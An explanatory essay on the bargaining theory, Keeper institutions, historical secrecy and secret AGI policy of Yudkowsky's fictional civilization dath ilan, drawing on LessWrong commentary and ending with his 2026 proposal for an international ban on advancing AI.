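The drawback is that the players sometimes destroy chips they both wanted. At a 7:5 split, they lose about 1.7 of the 12 chips on average. Some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky suggested the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining rule can avoid all waste and also give nobody a reason to lie about what they want.

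An adult supervisor, called a Watcher, keeps telling the children that a rejection isn't a punishment. The children roll a die to decide whether to reject an offer, and a child whose offer fails knows that the other child was only following the rule. As they keep playing, their ideas of fairness converge and they reject fewer offers.

People in laboratories on Earth reject low offers much more often. The table compares acceptance rates from one experiment with a version of Yudkowsky's rule for a $10 prize, which *Ultimatum game* gives as an example. The responder accepts an offer of q dollars with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. The exponent is slightly above 1 so that the proposer's expected gain falls gradually as the offer gets worse.

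| Offer to responder | People accept | Proposer expects from people | Rule accepts | Proposer expects under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% | $4.99 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% | $4.97 |

People may have good reason to reject low offers more often than this rule prescribes. If every responder accepts a $3 offer 70% of the time, the proposer can expect $4.90 from making one, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts $3 nine times out of ten, a proposer who can't tell responders apart does better by offering everyone $3. The rule therefore works best where few people accept low offers more often than it prescribes, which is a good reason to teach it to every child.

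### Fair pay for unequal work

In the children's next game, a fair split is harder to work out. Two children must work at separate stations to solve a puzzle and earn 12 chips, and sometimes one has much more to do. One child suggests that both report how hard they worked and split the chips in proportion.

Suppose one child's effort is worth 3 chips and the other's is worth 1. A proportional split gives them 9 and 3 chips, which leaves them 6 and 2 ahead after subtracting their effort. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the Shapley value, which dath ilani adults favour, gives a different split. Under it, each participant receives the average of what they would add by joining the group, taken over every possible order of joining.

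Neither child can earn anything alone, so whichever joins second adds the whole net gain of 12 − 4 = 8 chips. Each child joins second in half of the possible orders, so each should end up 4 chips ahead. The harder worker gets 3 + 4 = 7 chips and the other gets 1 + 4 = 5.

Both methods need honest reports, but a proportional split gives the child who did less a much stronger reason to lie. Claiming an effort of 2 instead of 1 would raise that child's share from 3 chips to 4.8 under a proportional split, but only from 5 to 5.5 under the Shapley value.

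The Shapley value is the only division that meets a short list of conditions, but a rational person could reject one of them. The result also depends on who counts as a participant. In one reader's parody of *planecrash*, Keltham agrees to Shapley shares with the hell-ruled state of Cheliax and then learns that a devil holds a veto over the project. All three are now indispensable, so his share falls from a half to a third. With 98 such devils it would be a hundredth. A group that expects Shapley shares can therefore gain by increasing the number of people who must consent.

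### A driver who won't swerve

Mikhail Samin, who writes on LessWrong, extended the jellychip rule to other games, including chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, both get 0, and if neither does, both lose 100. If they agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, each expects (5 − 1)/2 = 2, which Samin takes as the fair result.

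Suppose the other driver instead commits to going straight. If you swerve with probability p, that driver's expected payoff is 5p − 100(1 − p), or 105p − 100. This is less than the 2 they would expect from the coin toss as long as p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. So you can swerve 97% of the time, and the other driver will expect only 1.85.

The same calculation works for other games. If the other side gets R when you refuse, you should give in with a probability just below (F − R)/(D − R). In the ultimatum game R is zero, so the probability is just below F/D.

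Your average loss in the chicken example is 3.97, compared with 1 if you always swerved and 100 if you never did. The extra loss of about 3 over always swerving makes sense only if other drivers know your policy before they commit, and so mostly choose the coin toss.

### Threats and criminal law

The dath ilani refuse to give in to open threats at all, because people who give in receive more of them. One reader recalls Yudkowsky saying that dath ilan would let aliens destroy the universe rather than pay them $5 not to.

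Samin's method suggests that flat refusal is sometimes stricter than necessary. A highwayman who threatens to burn a merchant's silk unless he gets half of it contributes nothing, so his fair share is zero. If half the silk is worth 50 to him and burning it would leave him worse off by 1, the merchant can give in with a probability just below 1/51, or about 2%, and the highwayman would still expect to lose by making the threat. The merchant's policy is then close to flat refusal. But aliens who would die along with the universe have far more to lose, so even with a tiny chance of refusal, they would expect to lose by making their demand.

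A policy of refusing threats also needs a definition of a threat. In standard game theory, you threaten someone if you say you will respond to their action in a way that harms both of you. The dath ilani definition, as readers have reconstructed it, depends on whether the response would make sense even if it changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose a company tells its supplier that it will leave unless the supplier cuts prices by 5%. This is a useful warning if the company has found a cheaper supplier, but a threat if it has nowhere better to go and hopes it won't have to follow through.

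The ending of *planecrash* depends on this distinction. Keltham gains the power to destroy the world and demands that the gods shut down Hell. The gods negotiate because he really would rather destroy the world than leave it as it is. They would have refused if another god had put him in that position to gain bargaining power.

The same principle shapes dath ilan's criminal law, the subject of an essay in *Insights from Dath Ilan* (Udell, 2022), a collection of notes on *planecrash*. A punishment that exists only to frighten people is a threat, and it won't work on people who ignore threats. In the story, dath ilani think it foolish to build a civilization that would stop working if its people became more rational. They would rather keep dangerous people away from possible victims. Sending killers to live elsewhere protects others even if it deters nobody. In the world where Keltham lands,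 governments crucify people who don't pay their taxes, which is useful only if it scares others into paying.

Dath ilan's land rent fits the principle well. If a tenant stops paying, Governance can rent the land to the next-highest bidder, so eviction makes sense even if it never persuades anyone to pay.

Theft is a more awkward case. A dath ilani whose shirt is stolen may spend more than the shirt is worth to catch the thief, because less harm is done if the first victim catches the thief than if the tenth does. But getting the shirt back doesn't make theft unprofitable. If the shirt is worth $20 and victims catch one thief in four, a thief who only has to return the shirt when caught still gains $15 on average. Removing that gain requires a penalty of at least $60 on top of returning the shirt. Such a penalty is meant to change the thief's behaviour, so it looks like a threat. The dath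 ilani could reply that the thief has no fair claim to the shirt, and that the penalty only removes the expected profit from taking it.

### When each side thinks it is being fair

The jellychip rule has the same problem. Rejecting an offer of 5 chips leaves both players worse off, so a policy of sometimes rejecting it is a threat by the standard definition. Defenders of the rule reply that it still lets the proposer get a full fair share. The highwayman's demand, by contrast, leaves the merchant worse off than if the two had never met.

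This is a good reply when both sides agree on what is fair. When they disagree, each can accuse the other of making threats. In the 1950s, the American government threatened massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. Americans could call this deterrence, but a Soviet leader who thought the city rightly belonged to the East could call it extortion. The mathematics of the jellychip game can't settle that dispute, because it takes the fair shares as given.

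The rule limits the damage from small disagreements. If two players each think they deserve 7 of the 12 chips, the responder accepts a 7:5 proposal with probability 5/7, and they waste about 3.4 chips on average. If each thinks they deserve 9, the responder accepts only a third of the time, and the average waste rises to 8 chips.

Players could reduce the waste by changing their views of fairness after repeated rejections, as the children do. But if a player is known to adjust, a stubborn opponent has a reason to keep rejecting that player's offers. Samin thinks children can adjust to one another but adults dealing with aliens probably shouldn't. Refusing to adjust removes the opponent's reason to hold out, but the waste continues.

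The rule also requires you to know what the other side stands to gain and lose. Suppose the committed driver in the game of chicken has a sturdy lorry and would lose only 10 in a crash. You should then swerve less than 12/15, or 80%, of the time. If you swerve 97% of the time because you think the driver would lose 100, the driver's expected gain is 4.55, which makes the commitment very worthwhile. A driver who plans to make threats should therefore pretend that a crash would hurt them more than it would. If you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin advises refusing, but in this game refusing guarantees a crash if the other driver is serious.

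Advance commitments create another problem. A responder who irrevocably commits to rejecting anything below $9 seems to leave the proposer no better choice than to offer $9. But the proposer could also commit to offering only $1. Each therefore wants to commit first, and if both make these commitments, they get nothing. LessWrong writers call this a commitment race.

Dath ilani ignore who committed first. If a robot rejects everything below $9, they offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, so its designer expects less than $5 and has no reason to build such robots. They don't apply this rule to nature. If a field yields less grain than they think fair, they still harvest it, because nobody designed the field to extract concessions from them.

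Some cases fall in between. A company can have customers deal with staff who have no authority to give refunds, so customers can bargain with them about as little as with a field. One suggestion on LessWrong is to treat whoever gains from the arrangement, here the company, as the real bargainer. This seems right when the company is easy to identify, but it gives people a reason to hide their part in such arrangements.

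Functional decision theory doesn't produce fair splits by itself. According to *Ultimatum game*, a responder who uses this kind of theory against a causal decision theorist can hold out for $9 and get it. The article says that nobody has derived a formal solution for a game between two people who both use such a theory, and it presents Yudkowsky's rule as an informal suggestion. A LessWrong commenter argued that a target's reason for ignoring threats is also a threatener's reason for ignoring refusals. Unless something breaks that symmetry, the theory doesn't show that the threatener must be the one to back down.

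### Dividing gains without rewarding threats

One line of work looks for a definition of a fair share that doesn't reward the ability to do harm. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explains how an existing formula, the CoCo value, does reward it. The formula starts from a fallback in which each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, then splits equally the total gain from cooperating instead. If you find a way to do something that you don't care about but your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value can entitle you to an extra $500.

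Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, partly inspired by trying to predict how *planecrash* would end. In the simplest case, Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. She pays him just enough that the action that is best for them jointly leaves him as well off as the one he would otherwise choose for himself.

For example, suppose Bob can work alone, which gives him 40 and Alice nothing, or work with her, which gives him 30 and her 50. He might also be able to wreck her shop, which would give him 35 and cost her 100. The table shows what each should end up with after any payments.

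| Method | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value, if Bob can't wreck the shop | 60 | 20 |
| CoCo value, if he can | 107.5 | −27.5 |
| ROSE value, in either case | 40 | 40 |

The wrecking option doesn't affect the ROSE value because Bob would rather work alone. If wrecking the shop gave him 50, his share would rise to 50, and Alice would have to pay him 10 more to leave the shop alone. Diffractor counts this as a remaining weakness. A commenter disagreed, arguing that it is reasonable to pay people to give up something that really benefits them. By the dath ilani test, Bob isn't making a threat, though there may still be good reason to outlaw wrecking shops.

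Another reader objected that the ROSE value is unfair to a baker who has spent $1 on ingredients and would throw the loaf away if Alice didn't buy it, because she needs to pay only a cent for it. To cover their costs, the baker would have to agree on a price of at least $1.01 before baking, while they can still refuse to bake. Games where the players can't pay each other can also have several ROSE solutions, so the players may have to bargain again over which to use.

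A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* questioned the idea that a rational opponent won't take extreme threats seriously. Followers of functional decision theory can choose whatever policy gets the best result. The commenter argued that in a game of chicken, they should be willing to go straight if bargaining breaks down, because that willingness would make the other driver swerve.

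## The Keepers, hidden history and the secret response to AI

The Keepers are an order of dath ilani who have trained much harder in reasoning than ordinary citizens. They hold numbered ranks, swear binding oaths and manage infohazards, which is true information that does harm when it spreads. They also act as a counterweight to Governance.

An inventor who suspects that an idea is dangerous can't find out without discussing it with somebody, and in dath ilan that person is a Keeper. The dath ilani counterpart of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction on Earth in 1933, took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers first and told Governance only later.

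People trust Keepers mainly because Keepers do what they have promised, however much trouble it causes. Governance relies on this to control its own army. A Keeper under oath can stop politicians from dismissing or demoting the head of the military or cutting their pay. If the Legislators and the Chief Executive order the troops to crush all resistance, the head of the military can refuse and keep the job. This works even if the Keeper isn't wise, as long as nobody can bully them.

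Keepers are also very good at reading people. At the end of *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, fifty of them fly in to question the passengers of the sabotaged plane, in case one is a criminal. A Keeper asks Keltham to guess aloud what has happened and watches how he breathes and hesitates. A criminal would have to work out how much an innocent passenger would guess, instead of simply guessing. Keltham agrees on condition that she release nothing until he has heard the reasons and approved, and she confirms his terms before starting. He also learns that the conspiracy was so capable that the Keepers won't permit it to exist, a decision nobody in the story votes on.

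### Bets that nobody explains

Keepers occasionally bet against a proposal in prediction markets without giving a reason. Keltham's example is a plan to teach average children more computer science. The Keepers bet that people would later vote that the plan had been a bad idea. Keltham has never learned why, and supposes that the subject damages some people's thinking. He admits that proposals the Keepers bet against mostly don't go ahead, and that corrupted Keepers could steer Civilization this way.

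It can make sense to follow such a bet even with serious doubts about the Keepers. Suppose people think a school programme is 80% likely to turn out well, and honest Keepers oppose 90% of bad programmes and 5% of good ones. If they oppose this one, the chance that it is good falls to 18%, and Governance should drop it. If the Keepers might instead be corrupt, and would then oppose the programme whatever its merits, Governance should still drop it unless the chance of corruption is above about 19%.

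Corrupt Keepers would therefore get their way long before most people believed they were corrupt. They would also risk very little money, because once Governance drops the programme, traders in the conditional market get their stakes back and nobody finds out how the programme would have gone.

Keltham doesn't think a different arrangement would help. Some Keepers can supposedly control people just by talking to them, so a corrupt order could put a hidden Keeper beside the head of the military without needing an official post there. He concludes that worrying stops being useful beyond some level of paranoia, which is probably true for him but not very reassuring.

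### Life behind the Great Screen

Dath ilani call the hiding of their history the Great Screen. Governance has told them little about the reason for it, except that it involved nothing that violated physics. According to Glowfic Wiki, the Screen was very expensive.

Some losses are small, such as not knowing who invented a popular rule for writing adventure stories, because readers reinvented it right after the second stage of the screening. But citizens also can't look up how earlier governments went wrong or whether earlier Keepers abused their position. The lesson about the grassy plain and the yearly rehearsals of revolt partly make up for this by teaching through reasoning and practice what other societies learn from the past, although the rehearsals only cover dangers that the organizers think of.

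The Screen also makes the plot of *planecrash* more believable. The government of Cheliax hides its nature from Keltham while he teaches its wizards logic and science. He would be much harder to fool if he had read about secret police and show trials.

Readers usually connect the Screen with artificial intelligence. The most detailed criticism of that explanation is Ozy Brennan's fan fiction *dark ilan*, in which a cheese inspector named Vellam has worked out that thinking machines are possible and gone to live in the secret AI laboratory. Vellam tells a Keeper that hiding history makes no sense, because dath ilan's self-driving cars and programs that trade in prediction markets are much bigger hints than knowing whether fire came before farming. The Keeper replies that the real secret is how quickly computers improve. Vellam answers that this would justify hiding only a century or two before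 the first computer, and that faster progress would mean there was less history to hide.

One could reply that if only two centuries were missing, curious people would know exactly where to look. Hiding everything gives less away, but the loss is enormous. Brennan's own solution is a joking one, that the Screen conceals magic, alien superintelligences and the fact that cats are sapient. The joke works because AI seems too small a secret to explain so much concealment.

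### A village that lies to its children

Dath ilan also deceives people temporarily and later tells them so. In Yudkowsky's short story *Lies Told To Children* (2022), the narrator grew up in a village of about three thousand people. Teachers and censored television taught the children that every sapient life is precious, but the teachers despised a few red-haired pupils, whose ancestors had supposedly committed terrible crimes in a distant city. Red-haired adults swept the corridors in silence while other people shoved them aside. A force called Security took one of them away, and nobody saw him again. The other children copied the adults and called redheads "dirty reds".

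The narrator finds a red-haired man behind a hill with blood on his trousers. He is hiding because he told someone that his people deserved better treatment. The narrator helps him escape and lies to a Security officer, who pulls out a photograph of the rescue. When the officer asks why, the narrator says that every sapient life is precious and that nobody has given a good argument for making an exception of people with red hair.

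The officer smiles, and the narrator's parents rush in. Security doesn't exist, and the adults had staged the persecution to measure children's kindness and resistance to pressure to be cruel. They were looking in particular for a known fault, where children learn a general rule about treating people decently but don't apply it to some group. Large policy decisions depended on the results, which would also settle a twenty-year-old prediction market with millions of hours of labour staked on it. The narrator asks to be paid, and gets at least as much as the parents did.

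The adults couldn't have run this test openly, because children who knew about it would have behaved well. But they spent years teaching real children to despise people, and the children hadn't agreed to it. The narrator, who did unusually well, is proud of the experience. A child who had happily joined in might remember it differently. Still, unlike ordinary citizens under the Great Screen, the narrator eventually learns the truth, gets paid and can tell everyone about it.

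### The highest Keeper's request

The largest secret concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason about as many kinds of things as a person can, and perhaps much better. A few generations before Thellim's time, the highest Keeper called the Nine Legislators to a secret meeting, and together they then summoned the 324 Representatives to an emergency closed assembly. The Keeper told the Representatives that the universe was more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization must turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

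She wanted Governance to slow or halt several major technologies and enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anybody had considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's smart people, including those in future generations, would appear to burn out or retire but would really be working on a new project under maximum security. If "smart" means the most able one in a thousand, that is 200,000 people in a population of a billion. With forty-year careers, about 5,000 would have to leave public life every year.

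She could have explained her reasons to the Representatives, but chose not to because nobody had yet set up ways to stop the information from spreading.

The highest Keeper then destroyed her own brain, giving up any chance of revival, and the Representatives adopted her plan. One LessWrong reader found this inconsistent with Yudkowsky's explanation, in the same passage, that dath ilani would ignore such a sacrifice because rewarding it would mean that only suicidal people became leaders. Another reader suggested that the Representatives had to choose between two unlikely explanations, that a Keeper had gone mad or that things really were that bad, and believed the second because they were so confident in the sanity of Keepers. On that reading, her death showed that she was sincere, but she could still have been wrong, and the Representatives needed the argument she was withholding to judge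 whether she was.

The 2014 version has no such scene, so its narrator has to infer the project from what was missing at home. Nobody in dath ilan discussed nanotechnology, engineered viruses or advanced machine intelligence, although its leading figures must have thought of them. Computing had stalled about ten years before he left, though he is fairly sure dath ilan could have built faster chips. He also guesses that decision theory got so much publicity because the leaders wanted as many people as possible to check the theory their AI developers were using.

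In the Facebook session, Yudkowsky added that schools teach related ideas under cover stories about hypothetical aliens and failing economies. This partly answers the complaint that secrecy leaves too few people to find mistakes, because millions can check the theory without knowing what it is for, although they can't check the machines.

### A 97% chance of coming back

About a hundred dath ilani a year die beyond recovery. Civilization freezes the rest of its dead in the hope of reviving them, and markets in which Keepers may trade put the chance that this will work at 97%. A dath ilani explains that this is like making thirty such predictions and getting one wrong.

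Readers take the number as a statement about AI because frozen people can return only if Civilization survives until it can revive them. An AI that wiped out humanity would make that impossible, so the chance of avoiding one must be at least 97%. If revival took a century, the combined risk from all causes could average at most about one in 3,300 a year. Yudkowsky has confirmed privately that he means dath ilan would, in 97% of cases, solve alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

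Without his confirmation, the inference would be weaker, because Civilization might learn to revive people without ever building AGI. The price would then show only that Civilization was good at avoiding disasters. Some readers doubt that anyone could be so confident of repairing a human brain without an AI's help.

Traders who only want to make money would also ignore the risk of extinction when betting on revival, because nobody would be left to pay them if humanity died out. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of extinction, and revival is 97% likely if humanity survives. The true chance of revival is then 48.5%, but these traders would keep the price near 97%. For the same reason, the captain in the aviation story declines to trust the prices of assets that would be worthless if Civilization had vanished. The 97% is informative about extinction only if the Keepers trade to report what they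 believe, even where they could never collect.

### Whether the secret would hold

One reader of the Facebook session couldn't see how a culture of transparency could contain a hidden conspiracy to hold back technology. The LessWrong post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues more generally that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone.

That seems too strong, because a leak can die out. If each person who hears the secret tells 0.5 others on average, a leak reaches about two people before it stops. At 0.9 it reaches about ten, and above one it can spread to the whole population. The dath ilani learn from childhood to keep quiet about infohazards, which might well keep the average below one. A defender of the setting pointed out that most people on Earth have never heard of some world-changing ideas that specialists discuss freely, so a culture that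 valued discretion could keep even its fringes quiet.

Discretion is less useful against people who discover the secret independently, as Vellam does. In Brennan's account, one in ten of the laboratory's residents arrive that way. A population with an average IQ of 143 should produce many people like him, and the project would need to recruit or silence all of them.

The same sceptical reader thought competition would defeat the slowdown in computing. The company with the fastest chips would drive the others out of business, so the industry could stop only if everyone agreed to stop, and people would notice. In the glowfic version, however, Governance can restrict chips openly and hide only the reason. A chip factory would also struggle to find investors once the Keepers had bet against it, and a company under a world government can't move to a more permissive country. The objection is stronger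 against the 2014 version, where progress stalls and nobody asks why.

A harder objection to answer is that citizens can't check the people who decide what they may know. Vellam complains that in years of training about infohazards he has never seen proof of a dangerous one, not even a small one for demonstration. The Keepers did have to persuade elected Representatives, but the Representatives approved the plan without hearing the reasons, so this check depended mostly on trusting the Keepers. People who work on preventing engineered pandemics on Earth face a similar complaint, that outsiders can't assess policies when the experts won't describe the threat.

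Dath ilan could check the Keepers better without publishing the secret. For example, a lottery could choose a few citizens each year to read the Keepers' records under oath and report only whether the secrecy was still justified. The Keepers could also seal the reason for each unexplained bet until a set date. Neither safeguard would stop a Keeper who can control people by talking, but both would make ordinary self-serving secrecy riskier.

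### What Yudkowsky asks of Earth

On Earth, Yudkowsky argues publicly for stopping AI short of superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he calls for an international ban on making AI more capable. Governments would gather the expensive chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of datacentres, where companies could use them only under international supervision. He thinks a national ban would be useless, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere else.

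If a country built an unsupervised datacentre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky first proposed this in *Time* magazine in 2023. He wants governments to announce the policy plainly in advance, since wars have started when one side misunderstood what the other would do. By the dath ilani definition this is a warning rather than a threat, because the strike would remove the datacentre even if it deterred nobody. The warning can prevent a war only if every government knows about it. Dath ilan's single government had no rival to warn, so it could keep its response to AI secret.

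He also asks for much less surveillance than the highest Keeper did. He argues that governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without the worldwide tyranny that critics say a ban would need. For nearly everyone, the new law would only forbid smuggling chips and building an illegal datacentre.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He condemns such attacks and argues that they can't work, because other researchers and companies would carry on. He also rejects the idea that people should stop criticizing AI companies in case a disturbed person reacts violently. A Keeper might see that risk as a reason for silence, but Yudkowsky thinks the danger from AI is so important that the public has to discuss it.

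One commenter objected that state force isn't always predictable, because governments make exceptions to their own rules. The treaty would depend on governments that distrust each other, and none would accept a secret argument from another's experts. But they could count chips and inspect buildings themselves.
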